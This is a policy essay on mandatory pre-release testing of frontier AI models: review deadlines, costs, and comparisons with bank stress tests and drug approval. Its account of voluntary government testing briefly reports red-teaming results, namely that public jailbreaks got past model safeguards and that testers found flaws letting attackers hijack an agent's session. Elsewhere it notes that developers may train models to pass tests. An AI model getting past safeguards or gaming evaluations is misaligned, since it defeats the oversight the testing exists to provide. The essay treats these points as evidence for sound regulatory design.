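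The wording could restrict careful developers while doing little to stop careless ones. A cautious company might assume the higher figure and hold back a model it could lawfully release. A bolder company would notice that the ban was hard to enforce. The state would have to prove an unreasonable risk before anyone was hurt, using evidence held mostly by the company, whose experts would argue for the lower figure. Even if the state won, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would earn back a $10 million fine in about nine hours.

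"Imminent" is no clearer, because the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year arguably creates a present risk as soon as people can use it. On that reading, the Secretary could act against any model that poses a catastrophic risk. But a court might decide that the harm itself has to be close, and then the Secretary couldn't act against a model that helps someone build a weapon if the weapon takes a year to build.

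A numerical pass mark avoids these arguments. The sample rule could bar release unless the trial rules out that the model more than doubles novices' success rate. The developer could check this before announcing a launch date, and a court could check it afterwards. The false alarms would at least be predictable. But the pass mark covers only the dangers that someone has thought to measure, and developers may train a model to do well on that test alone.

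A third option is a duty to justify, which requires the developer to explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable, with its evidence and the best objections. The authority may reject the argument only by identifying the step that fails. This works for dangers that have no agreed test, but two companies with equally risky models may get different decisions because one writes better or has a reviewer who is more easily persuaded. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed", but CAISI couldn't stop a release if the explanation was poor.

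A legislature could set different standards for different risks. It could set a numerical threshold for how much a model may help novices with biological weapons, since trials exist for that risk. For loss of control, where there are no such trials, it could require a justification instead. It could apply the "unreasonable risk" standard only to developers that conceal evidence, since they have weak grounds to complain about uncertainty.

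Leaving the definition to an agency also risks delay. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The statute should therefore include a provisional definition that applies until the agency replaces it.

### How many teams a 30-day deadline needs

Suppose developers release 25 covered models a year and each review takes 30 days. The average number under review is

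25 × 30 / 365 ≈ 2.05

Two teams working every day of the year could finish 24 reviews, so even they would fall slightly behind. One team could finish 12, leaving 13 models in the queue after the first year, and the last of them would wait more than a year. Three teams could finish 36, but they could still fall behind when several developers launch together, as competitors often do.

The table shows what happens if six developers submit models on the same day. In the last column, silence counts as consent, so a developer may launch on day 30 if it has heard nothing.

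| Teams | Reviews possible in a year | Last of the six results, if developers must wait | Models launched without a finished review, if silence counts as consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | Day 180 | 5 of 6 |
| Three | 36 | Day 60 | 3 of 6 |

If the tester is small, an approval rule is thus restrictive, and a silence-is-consent rule lets many models through without a finished review. With only one team, that would happen to at least 13 of 25 releases in a year. Developers could also exploit the silence-is-consent rule by submitting models when they expected their competitors to do so. Three teams would reduce the problem, but if submissions came at random and every review could start immediately, four or more reviews would still overlap about 15% of the time.

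Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. With a 30-day extension, three teams could finish all six reviews by day 60, while one team could finish only two. An extension therefore solves bunching but can't make up for a permanent shortage of testers.

Shorter reviews would help more. If all 25 models get a five-day screening test and about a third, or eight, need the full 30-day review, the screenings take 125 team-days and the full reviews take 240. The total of 365 would keep one team busy all year with no slack, so two teams could cope with most periods when several models arrive together.

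The law also has to say when the clock starts. If it starts on submission, a developer can use up the tester's time by sending an incomplete model, or one with too little computing power to test it. If it starts whenever the tester feels ready, the deadline means nothing. A clause could deal with both:

CAISI must tell the developer within three days whether its submission is complete. The review then lasts up to 30 days, and CAISI may extend it once by 30 days if it gives written reasons. If CAISI still has no result, the developer may offer the model through its own servers, but may not publish the weights until the review ends or a court orders otherwise.

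If CAISI does not respond, this clause treats a release as approved only if the developer can reverse it. Open-weight releases can't be reversed, so their developers could still wait a long time if CAISI were short of staff. The clause therefore lets them ask a court to set a final date.

### Appeals and emergencies

An appeal is of little use to a developer if it takes longer than the block on release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court. But a provisional order lasts only 45 days and may expire before a judge rules, so the quick administrative hearing would probably matter more. A statute should also specify whether a block stays in force during the appeal. The case for keeping it in force is strongest when the developer wants to publish weights, because a later win for the government would be useless once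 the weights were public.

Roll Call reports that Cruz would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety. Judges are better placed to decide whether officials followed a published method than whether a model can help design a virus. The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly reflects this by requiring the Secretary to apply any methods the Secretary has published that bear on a finding, and to attach the assessment. But a Secretary who has published no methods has no such duty, which is a reason not to publish any. Congress could fix this by requiring publication before the power takes effect, with an exception for unforeseen dangers.

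Courts will correct some false alarms but hardly any false passes, because developers appeal against blocks, while nobody has much reason to appeal when a dangerous model passes. The FRONTIER Act has two partial remedies. An IVO that decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must report this within seven days, and the Commerce Department can order an extra assessment to check the original one.

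Delaying a release can sometimes cause harm. If criminals are using a software flaw to shut down hospitals, and an unreleased model can find and repair the flaw, 30 days is too long to wait. The authority could permit release to named hospitals and security firms within 48 hours while the ordinary review continues. That permission should expire after a few weeks, or companies will describe ordinary launches as emergencies. A block can also be selective. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or channels, so an order could keep a model from the public while leaving it available to defenders.

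### Updates and internal use

The rules for reviewing updates can affect the tester's workload more than the number of new models does. If each of the 25 models gets four updates a year and every update needs a 30-day review, the average number of reviews under way at once rises from about two to more than ten. If a three-day check is enough for an update, the 100 checks take 300 team-days, which is less than a year's work for one extra team.

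OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for retesting but doesn't supply them. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in deployment, such as publishing a model's weights or adding a feature, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is nearly circular, because a developer must know whether the change calls for an assessment before it knows whether the definition applies. Because the definition also focuses on deployment, a developer that retrains a model to be much more capable and offers it through the same website may fall outside it, unless the result counts as a new model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

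A workable rule could let developers release security fixes immediately and have the tester check them afterwards. Other updates would need a full review only if the model gained a listed tool, the developer published its weights, or a quick test showed a large gain in a dangerous ability. That test should compare the model with the last fully reviewed version, so that a series of small gains can't add up unnoticed.

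A release deadline also misses models that a company uses only internally, perhaps with access to systems that no customer would get. Under OpenAI's blueprint, certified outside assessors would periodically examine highly capable models in internal use. The Secretary's emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could also cover internal use.

For a compulsory test, the drafter needs some other event from which to count the deadline. The first internal use would be too early, because the developer has to run the model to test it. A better starting point is when the developer first lets the model work on company systems without close supervision, for example to change training code. Officials can't see this from outside, so the developer would have to notify them. The rule would depend on incident reports, audits and whistleblowers to catch a developer that didn't.

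## Estimating what a testing rule costs: AI, bank stress tests and drug approval

The costs of a testing rule are the tests themselves, the paperwork, the delay during review, and the products that companies decide not to launch. People who quote a figure for "the cost of AI regulation" usually mean the paperwork, because it's the easiest to add up.

| Cost | What it includes | How well anyone can measure it |
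|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Testers' time, computing, laboratory work | Well, from invoices and timesheets |
| Paperwork | Documents, internal procedures, audits | Fairly well, though companies would do some of it anyway |
| Delay | What developers and users lose during the review | Anyone can count the days, but the loss per day depends on assumptions |
| Products never launched | Models and tools that nobody gets to use | Only by comparing places or periods with different rules |

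Test costs vary widely. METR's OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that evaluations, documents and quality management under a draft of the EU AI Act would together cost 0.07% to 1.34% as much as building a general-purpose model, or about $210,000 to $4 million for a $300 million model.

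The Future Society tried to err on the high side. It assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full time for three months on each model, and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first. But that staffing comes to only 15 months of one person's work, while the novice trial took four people more than a year. The estimate is reasonable for a rule that requires written tests and red teaming, but too low for one that requires laboratory trials.

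### The European figure

The best-known estimate is that the EU AI Act would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 up front and €71,400 a year. It comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission ordered before proposing the act. The estimate is for a company with 100 employees that brings one high-risk product, such as a medical device, to market. The numbers came from two interviews with one expert at the electronics company Philips. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at a workshop considered them the most realistic estimates.

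Most of the money goes on a quality management system, meaning a company's written procedures for designing, checking and correcting its products.

| Up-front item | Company with no such system | Company that already has one |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train 100 employees | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the quality system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
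| Information security system, with audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Document the quality system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Document the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of the product documents | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| **Total** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |

Only €13,000 to €37,500 of this is specific to the product, so a second product would cost far less than the first. The list includes no money for testing the AI. Renda and colleagues estimated separately that work on accuracy and robustness would cost about €10,700 per product, including €5,000 for outside security testing. For another approval route they assumed €10,000 of further testing, but the experts they consulted thought it might cost more because there were no common procedures for testing AI.

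The yearly €71,400 covers a €9,000 audit and one full-time employee. Renda and colleagues say that in companies that already have a quality system, this employee's work is indistinguishable from normal practice. Yet their table includes the full amount for those companies too.

Others soon drew unsupported claims from the study's numbers. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, announced a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act. The €31 billion total appears to come from another of the study's figures, a yearly compliance cost of 17% of an AI system's value. Multiplying 17% by the study's high forecast of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025, about €182 billion, gives €31 billion.

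*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from Andrea Renda's institute, CEPS, objected that the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. Even for those, the 17% applied in full only to companies that had done none of the required work before. With both corrections and the cost of outside assessment included, the study's yearly totals add up to about €4.4 billion over the same five years, a seventh of the headline figure.

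Mueller also wrote that a typical small or medium-sized company would pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. CEPS called this too high and suggested that the think tank had added €71,400 to €330,000. It probably had, but the study adds the costs in the same way, and gives €264,400 to €401,450 as the first-year cost for a company of 100 people with no quality system. Mueller's figure is correct for such a company, but Mueller was wrong to call that company typical. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had quality systems, and that counting their cost would be "misleading". But a software start-up with no experience of regulated products might well not have one.

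Voss (2022), a paper from a Member of the European Parliament, extended the claim. It assumed an average small or medium-sized company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, and concluded that the cost would cut profits by 40%. That could be true in the first year, but in later years the €71,400 would cut profits by about 7%. By November 2023 the figure was being quoted in the United States. *Overregulating AI Will Disrupt Markets and Discourage Competition* (2023), a Bloomberg Government opinion piece by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, presented it as an EU estimate of what the act may cost developers and didn't mention quality systems.

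The figure is therefore poor evidence for or against compulsory testing of frontier models. It covers a different kind of product and very little testing. Renda and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not estimate the cost of delayed market entry, which could be the largest cost for a frontier model.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a year and a review holds it back for 30 days. The revenue it defers is

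$1 billion × 30 / 365 ≈ $82 million

How much of that the developer loses depends on what happens during the month and afterwards. These cases are invented:

| Case | Developer's loss |
|---|---|
| A rival's better model ends sales on a fixed date, so the developer never recovers the month | $82m of revenue |
| Customers keep using the developer's previous model, which earns $700m a year | $25m of revenue |
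| The developer needs 20 of the 30 days for its own preparations anyway | $27m of revenue |
| The model sells for two full years whenever it starts | About $15m, from receiving the money a month later (at 10% a year) |

All four figures overstate lost profit, because the developer also avoids the cost of running the model for a month. Society's loss differs from the developer's. If customers buy a competitor's model instead, the competitor gains what the developer loses, and customers lose only whatever the new model would have done better. But if the model would have found new drugs or repaired dangerous software, users could lose far more than they would have paid for it.

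In the worst case, the delay costs $2.7 million a day. A developer would lose less by paying for a second $1.9 million trial than by waiting one more day. If an extra testing team costs $5 million a year, it pays for itself by saving two days on one such launch. Critics of slow reviews and supporters of thorough ones therefore both have reason to want more testers, because saving money on staff can cost more in delays than it saves.

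False alarms can cost more than the ordinary review. The FRONTIER Act's two emergency orders could together hold a model back for 135 days without renewal, which would defer about $370 million on the same product.

### Who pays the fixed costs

A large company can spread the cost of a test over more customers. Renda and colleagues assumed that half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system is the same for companies of any size. On that assumption, a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, which is less than the 100-person company would pay in total but about 60% more per employee. Some of the companies they interviewed said they might avoid making regulated AI systems altogether. A count of compliance costs would miss the loss of those products, and the total would look smaller because fewer companies were paying.

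Drafters can protect small firms with the revenue thresholds discussed earlier, or pay for tests from a shared fund. The choice also depends on who would otherwise end up paying. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that a study of compliance costs alone leaves out the costs that companies pass on to consumers and the effects of uncertainty and greater public trust.

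For open-weight developers, recovering the cost of testing is a harder problem than being small. A company that sells access to its model can raise the price slightly to cover testing. A university or company that gives the weights away has no such income, although thousands of other firms may benefit from the model. The model also needs the more expensive kind of test, in which testers retrain it. If the developer has to pay, it may keep the weights private or never build the model, and the loss falls mostly on potential users who had no part in that decision.

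That is a good reason to subsidise the test, but a weak reason to waive it for a release that nobody can reverse. The law should also avoid making firms pay repeatedly for the same test. If 1,000 firms fine-tuned one open model and each needed a $400,000 evaluation, the total would be $400 million. Testing the original thoroughly once, then cheaply screening the riskier modifications, would cost a small fraction of that.

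### How a bank stress test works

Bank stress tests, which Boddy and Joseph cite as a parallel, are a useful comparison for anyone drafting an AI rule because they have a long record, including complaints about cost and vagueness.

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer. Regulators compare it with the bank's loans and investments, counting riskier ones more heavily:

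capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Take an invented bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. The American test has four steps:

1. **Scenario.** The Federal Reserve describes a severe recession. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) gives this year's version, in which unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.
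2. **Losses.** The Federal Reserve's models estimate how the bank would do. Suppose it would lose $9 billion on loans and trading, and earn $4 billion from its ordinary business.
3. **Resulting ratio.** Capital falls by $5 billion to $7 billion. If the assets stay the same, the ratio drops to 7%.
4. **Buffer.** The fall of five percentage points becomes the main part of the bank's stress capital buffer. Planned dividends add, say, half a point. On top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%, the bank must hold 5.5%, for a total of 10%.

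The bank has 12%, so it meets the requirement with $2 billion to spare. If its capital fell below the required level, it would face automatic limits on dividends, share repurchases and bonuses, but it could stay open and keep lending. A worse test result leads to a larger buffer, and there is no single mark at which the bank has to close. AI testing rules are seldom this gradual, though a legislature could get closer by linking test scores to the strength of safeguards or the number of permitted users.

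### The 2009 exercise

The first American test of this kind took place during the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) reports the results for the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets. Supervisors used one scenario close to the forecasts of the time and a worse one. They gave the banks typical loss rates for each kind of loan, let them argue for different rates, and checked the banks' answers against supervisors' own estimates.

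In the worse scenario, the 19 companies would lose $599.2 billion over two years. They would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans, a larger share than American banks lost in the early 1930s. Apart from capital, they would have $362.9 billion of income and reserves to cover the losses.

Each company needed enough capital to end 2010 with a ratio above 6% for a broad measure of capital and above 4% for common equity, which absorbs losses first. Nine companies already had enough. As of the end of 2008, the other ten needed $185 billion more. By the time the results came out in May, asset sales, other transactions and better earnings had covered $110.4 billion of that, leaving $74.6 billion to raise.

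Nearly the whole shortfall was in common equity. There was almost none on the broad measure, so hardly any bank would have failed if supervisors had used only that one. Similarly, an AI model may pass a test of written answers and fail one of practical help. The difference is that the 2009 supervisors could explain why common equity mattered more, since everyone agreed what it meant for a bank to run out of money.

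The companies had 30 days to write a plan and about six months to carry it out. Those that couldn't find private investors straight away could apply to the Treasury for capital to use until they did. The Federal Reserve also broke with its usual secrecy and published each company's result, to reduce uncertainty about which banks were sound. It could publish bad news more safely because it had already arranged a remedy. If a regulator announces that a released AI model can help build a weapon, and has no remedy ready, the main effect is to inform people who want to build one.

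### What the tests did to lending

The tests later became annual, and economists examined whether they made loans scarcer. In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), Kristle Cortés, Yuliya Demyanyk and colleagues compared small-business lending by banks affected by the tests with lending by other banks. The affected banks lent less and charged higher interest rates, mainly to risky borrowers. They tended to raise rates where they had branches and to withdraw where they had none. But the researchers found that total small-business credit didn't fall, because smaller banks that didn't take the tests replaced the lost lending.

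William Bassett and Jose Berrospide, economists at the Federal Reserve, compared the results of the official test with those of banks' own models. The official test often implies that a bank needs more capital. If the tests were restricting credit, banks with a larger gap between the two results should have lent less. Bassett and Berrospide found no sign that the extra capital unduly restricted loan growth. They worked for the institution that runs the test, but the first study's finding on total credit agrees with theirs.

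So the tests appear to have moved some lending from large banks to small ones without reducing the total much. An AI rule that covers only the largest developers could likewise move business to smaller ones. That would be harmless if smaller developers' models were less dangerous, as small banks are less dangerous to the financial system, but thresholds based on compute or revenue don't guarantee that they are.

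### Secret models and the banks' lawsuit

The banks' main objection was that the tests were unpredictable. The Federal Reserve published its scenarios each year but not the full models that turned them into losses, so a bank couldn't work out its capital requirement in advance. On 24 December 2024, several trade groups sued in a federal court in Ohio. In its complaint, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) said that requirements could vary widely from year to year, sometimes rising by billions of dollars for no evident reason. Banks then held extra capital to guard against changes in the test as well as losses, which left them less to lend.

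According to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024), the groups wanted public comment on how the Federal Reserve designs the tests. They did not ask the court to abolish the tests. The Federal Reserve had already announced plans to make changes, and the groups said they sued partly because a legal deadline was approaching.

Keeping the models secret makes it harder for banks to exploit loss estimates that are too low. Suppose a published model assumes that a certain kind of loan loses 2% in a recession, but a bank's own staff expect 6%. The bank can move $10 billion into those loans and collect the higher interest that risky loans pay. The test then shows a loss of $200 million where the bank itself expects $600 million, so its official result looks fine even though its real position has worsened.

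The Bank Policy Institute answered that supervisors could catch banks that did this, that the law should encourage banks to comply with a known standard, and that any loophole shows a weakness in the model that public comment could repair. The last answer is the strongest, but it assumes that outsiders report the loopholes they find. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr predicted that banks would object wherever a model overstated their losses and stay silent wherever it understated them, so that each round of comments would make the test easier.

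In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment. Barr voted against the October package. He calculated that three of the revised models would have shown banks with about $115 billion more capital after the hypothetical recession than the existing models did. Other changes were supposed to offset this, but he doubted the offset would last. He also feared that banks would all adopt the Federal Reserve's view of risk and neglect their own, and he pointed out that nobody can "un-disclose" a model.

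The consultation itself then caused a delay. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept banks' existing buffers while it collected comments. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this would let it correct any deficiencies in the models first, according to RegReport. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, replied that opening the models to comment had kept buffers at outdated levels. The June test went ahead, and Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported the smallest fall in the banks' total capital since the 2020 reform, but the result did not change how much capital they had to hold.

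The Federal Reserve finalized its stress test rules on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the vote was 6 to 1 and that the rules provide for yearly comment on scenarios and models. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that averaging begins in 2028, and that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly volatility of requirements without materially changing their overall level.

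Simple arithmetic produces about the same reduction. With a two-year average, each new requirement differs from the last by

(newest result − result from two years earlier) / 2

If results vary at random around a stable level, averaging halves the typical yearly change. But it also makes results respond more slowly. If a bank's projected fall in capital jumps from 3% to 7%, its averaged result in the first year is only 5%.

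Averaging would be a mistake for AI models. A bank changes little from one year to the next, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and averaging their scores would hide half of the jump that a regulator wants to find. Publishing the whole test would be worse, because developers can train a model on the questions. A regulator can give developers much of the predictability that banks wanted by publishing the dangers it tests for, its scoring method, the pass mark and retired questions, while keeping the current questions secret.

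Banking Dive reports that Barr preferred to stop using the tests to set capital requirements. Supervisors could then change the tests freely to look for new weaknesses. An AI regulator could likewise use a stable, predictable test to decide on release and a separate, changing one to look for new weaknesses. A bad result in the second test would lead to further questions, and perhaps to a new item in next year's release test.

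### Drug approval and the 1962 law

Bank stress tests provide little evidence about the fourth cost, products that never reach anyone. Drug regulation has the longest research record on it. Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that it was unsafe or extended the review. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and ended automatic approval. In the terms of the previous section, it moved from a rule under which silence counts as consent to full pre-clearance.

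The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic estimate of the cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He worked out how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market in the years before 1962, and used this to predict how many would have appeared without the law. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards, a drop Peltzman attributed to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing useful new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

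Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged his method in the same journal two years later. Any comparison of this type is difficult partly because other things changed around 1962. The easier discoveries may have run out, and a recent scandal over birth defects had made companies and doctors more careful.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas dealt with part of this problem in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had no equivalent law at the time. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law accounts for a further halving. That is still a large effect, but much smaller than the full sixfold fall.

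The birth defects came from thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women. It harmed about 10,000 babies. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the market. She used the older safety rule, since the 1962 law that people often credit did not yet exist. That law's main benefit was removing drugs that didn't work. The FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

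Kelsey's case also bears on the deadlines in the previous section. The application arrived in September 1960, and the link with birth defects became public in November 1961. Kelsey delayed approval for those 14 months by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. A strict 60-day limit with one 30-day extension would have expired about a year before the link became public. A clause that stops officials from stalling would sometimes also stop a reviewer whose suspicions are right but who can't yet prove them.

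From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to review deadlines in return. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the finding. Hiring more reviewers seems to have sped up approval without doing more harm than good, but it is less certain whether the deadlines made reviewers careless.

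### Where the comparisons break down

A bank fails when it runs out of capital, and both its critics and its managers accept the capital ratio as a rough measure of how close it is to failing. Regulators also have a century of loan-loss records. Nobody has an equivalent ratio for a general-purpose AI model, or a history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate one. A five-point fall in a bank's capital ratio during a stress test becomes a five-point buffer, but no accepted formula converts a model's score of 52% on a virology test into a number of extra safeguards.

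A drug company tests a particular dose on patients with a particular disease, then sells the same molecule it tested. A general-purpose model has no fixed use or form, which is also why licensing suits it poorly. Peltzman's numbers can't be applied to AI either, because the 1962 law added years of clinical trials, and a 30-day review might discourage far fewer products. His method would still be useful if some countries required testing and others did not, and if somebody had counted new models and their uses before the rules took effect.

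A narrower AI rule can supply part of what is missing. If the rule requires testing whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, the test has a defined use and a measurable outcome, much like a drug trial, except that the desired result is no effect. But when a model passes, the regulator learns almost nothing about whether it could help with cyberattacks.

The comparison with bank stress tests works best for AI used by banks. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British House of Commons warned in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that regulators' wait-and-see approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms' conduct, to run stress tests specific to AI. The Bank said at first that it had already taken steps to assess the risks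 and would consider the recommendations. The Authority welcomed the committee's attention to the subject but had earlier said it didn't plan special rules for AI.

Such a test could start from a scenario in which trading programs built on the same model all sell the same bonds within an hour, or in which an AI supplier that many banks depend on stops working for three days. Supervisors would then estimate each bank's losses and how long its customers would go without payments. They would only have to decide whether the bank could survive the underlying model's failure, not whether the model was safe in general. Making these estimates would be the hard part. Loss models for mortgages draw on decades of defaults, but there would be almost no historical data for modeling how hundreds of AI agents would react to one another in a panic.

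## How voluntary government testing has worked in the United States and Britain

Bank supervisors can order a bank to take a stress test, but CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers' consent. They have worked this way for more than two years, so someone drafting a compulsory testing rule can ask what developers handed over, what testers found and whether any release changed as a result.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

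CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each company agreed to provide major new models before and after their public release and to work with the institute on measuring and reducing risks. The institute could give feedback, but the announced terms gave it no say over release dates.

The US AI Safety Institute ran its first tests jointly with UK AISI in autumn 2024. The American testers gave an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 32.5% of them, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. The testers also found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) worked in most cases. In December, OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the same challenges. The institutes published both reports only after the models had gone on sale, so customers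 and legislators learned the results too late to influence either launch.

The most concrete public result came in 2025, when CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. Both flaws were in the product built around the model, so a rule that covered only the model would have missed them.

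On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the terms described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and specialists from other agencies may take part. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms.

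By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. If it did all of these after the first agreements, that is about two a month. It is hard to judge from this count how thorough the testing was, because an evaluation could take an afternoon or two months. CAISI did not say which models it tested, how long it had with each, or which releases changed as a result. It has published reports on only a handful of the evaluations, including one of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model weights anyone can download and test without an agreement.

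CAISI may have stopped publishing even its few public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI to pause them while agencies carried out the June order. CAISI's leadership had also been unsettled. Axios reported that one director, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job after four days.

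### Why policy changed in 2026

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos in April, giving access to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. When Anthropic proposed to give access to another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its customers and the government.

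Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back without any law requiring it, and officials had to consider what they would do if another developer decided differently. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, speaking of an order under which future models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, that is pre-clearance with the burden of proof on the developer. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a narrower idea, in which the Pentagon would test models that federal, state and local governments planned to use.

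President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that nothing should "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found two notable changes. The signed order cut early access from 90 days to 30 and gave the Commerce Secretary a formal place among the officials consulted. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who had been Vice President JD Vance's counsel, called it "practically the same document".

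### What Executive Order 14409 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up two things, including the classified benchmark that the National Security Agency uses to choose covered models. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI's parent agency is among those consulted.

The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

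- ask whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- choose, together with the government, the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, although many accounts describe the period as a month before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. A developer could give the government access for 30 days, then give selected companies access for six more weeks, and still follow the order. The argument over 90, 30 or 14 days was therefore about only the first part of the wait for public release.

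The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI can still test for biological weapons capabilities under its own agreements.

The order disclaims licensing only narrowly. Nothing in "this section" authorises a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, but officials can still use their existing powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. Another clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought officials were running a licensing scheme could not sue based on the disclaimer.

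Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that it was too vague about how the agency would choose models and partners. He feared that officials could "weaponize" this discretion against companies they were in dispute with, such as Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon contract.

### A framework that only some companies have read

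The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

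In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers because officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the records and received 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

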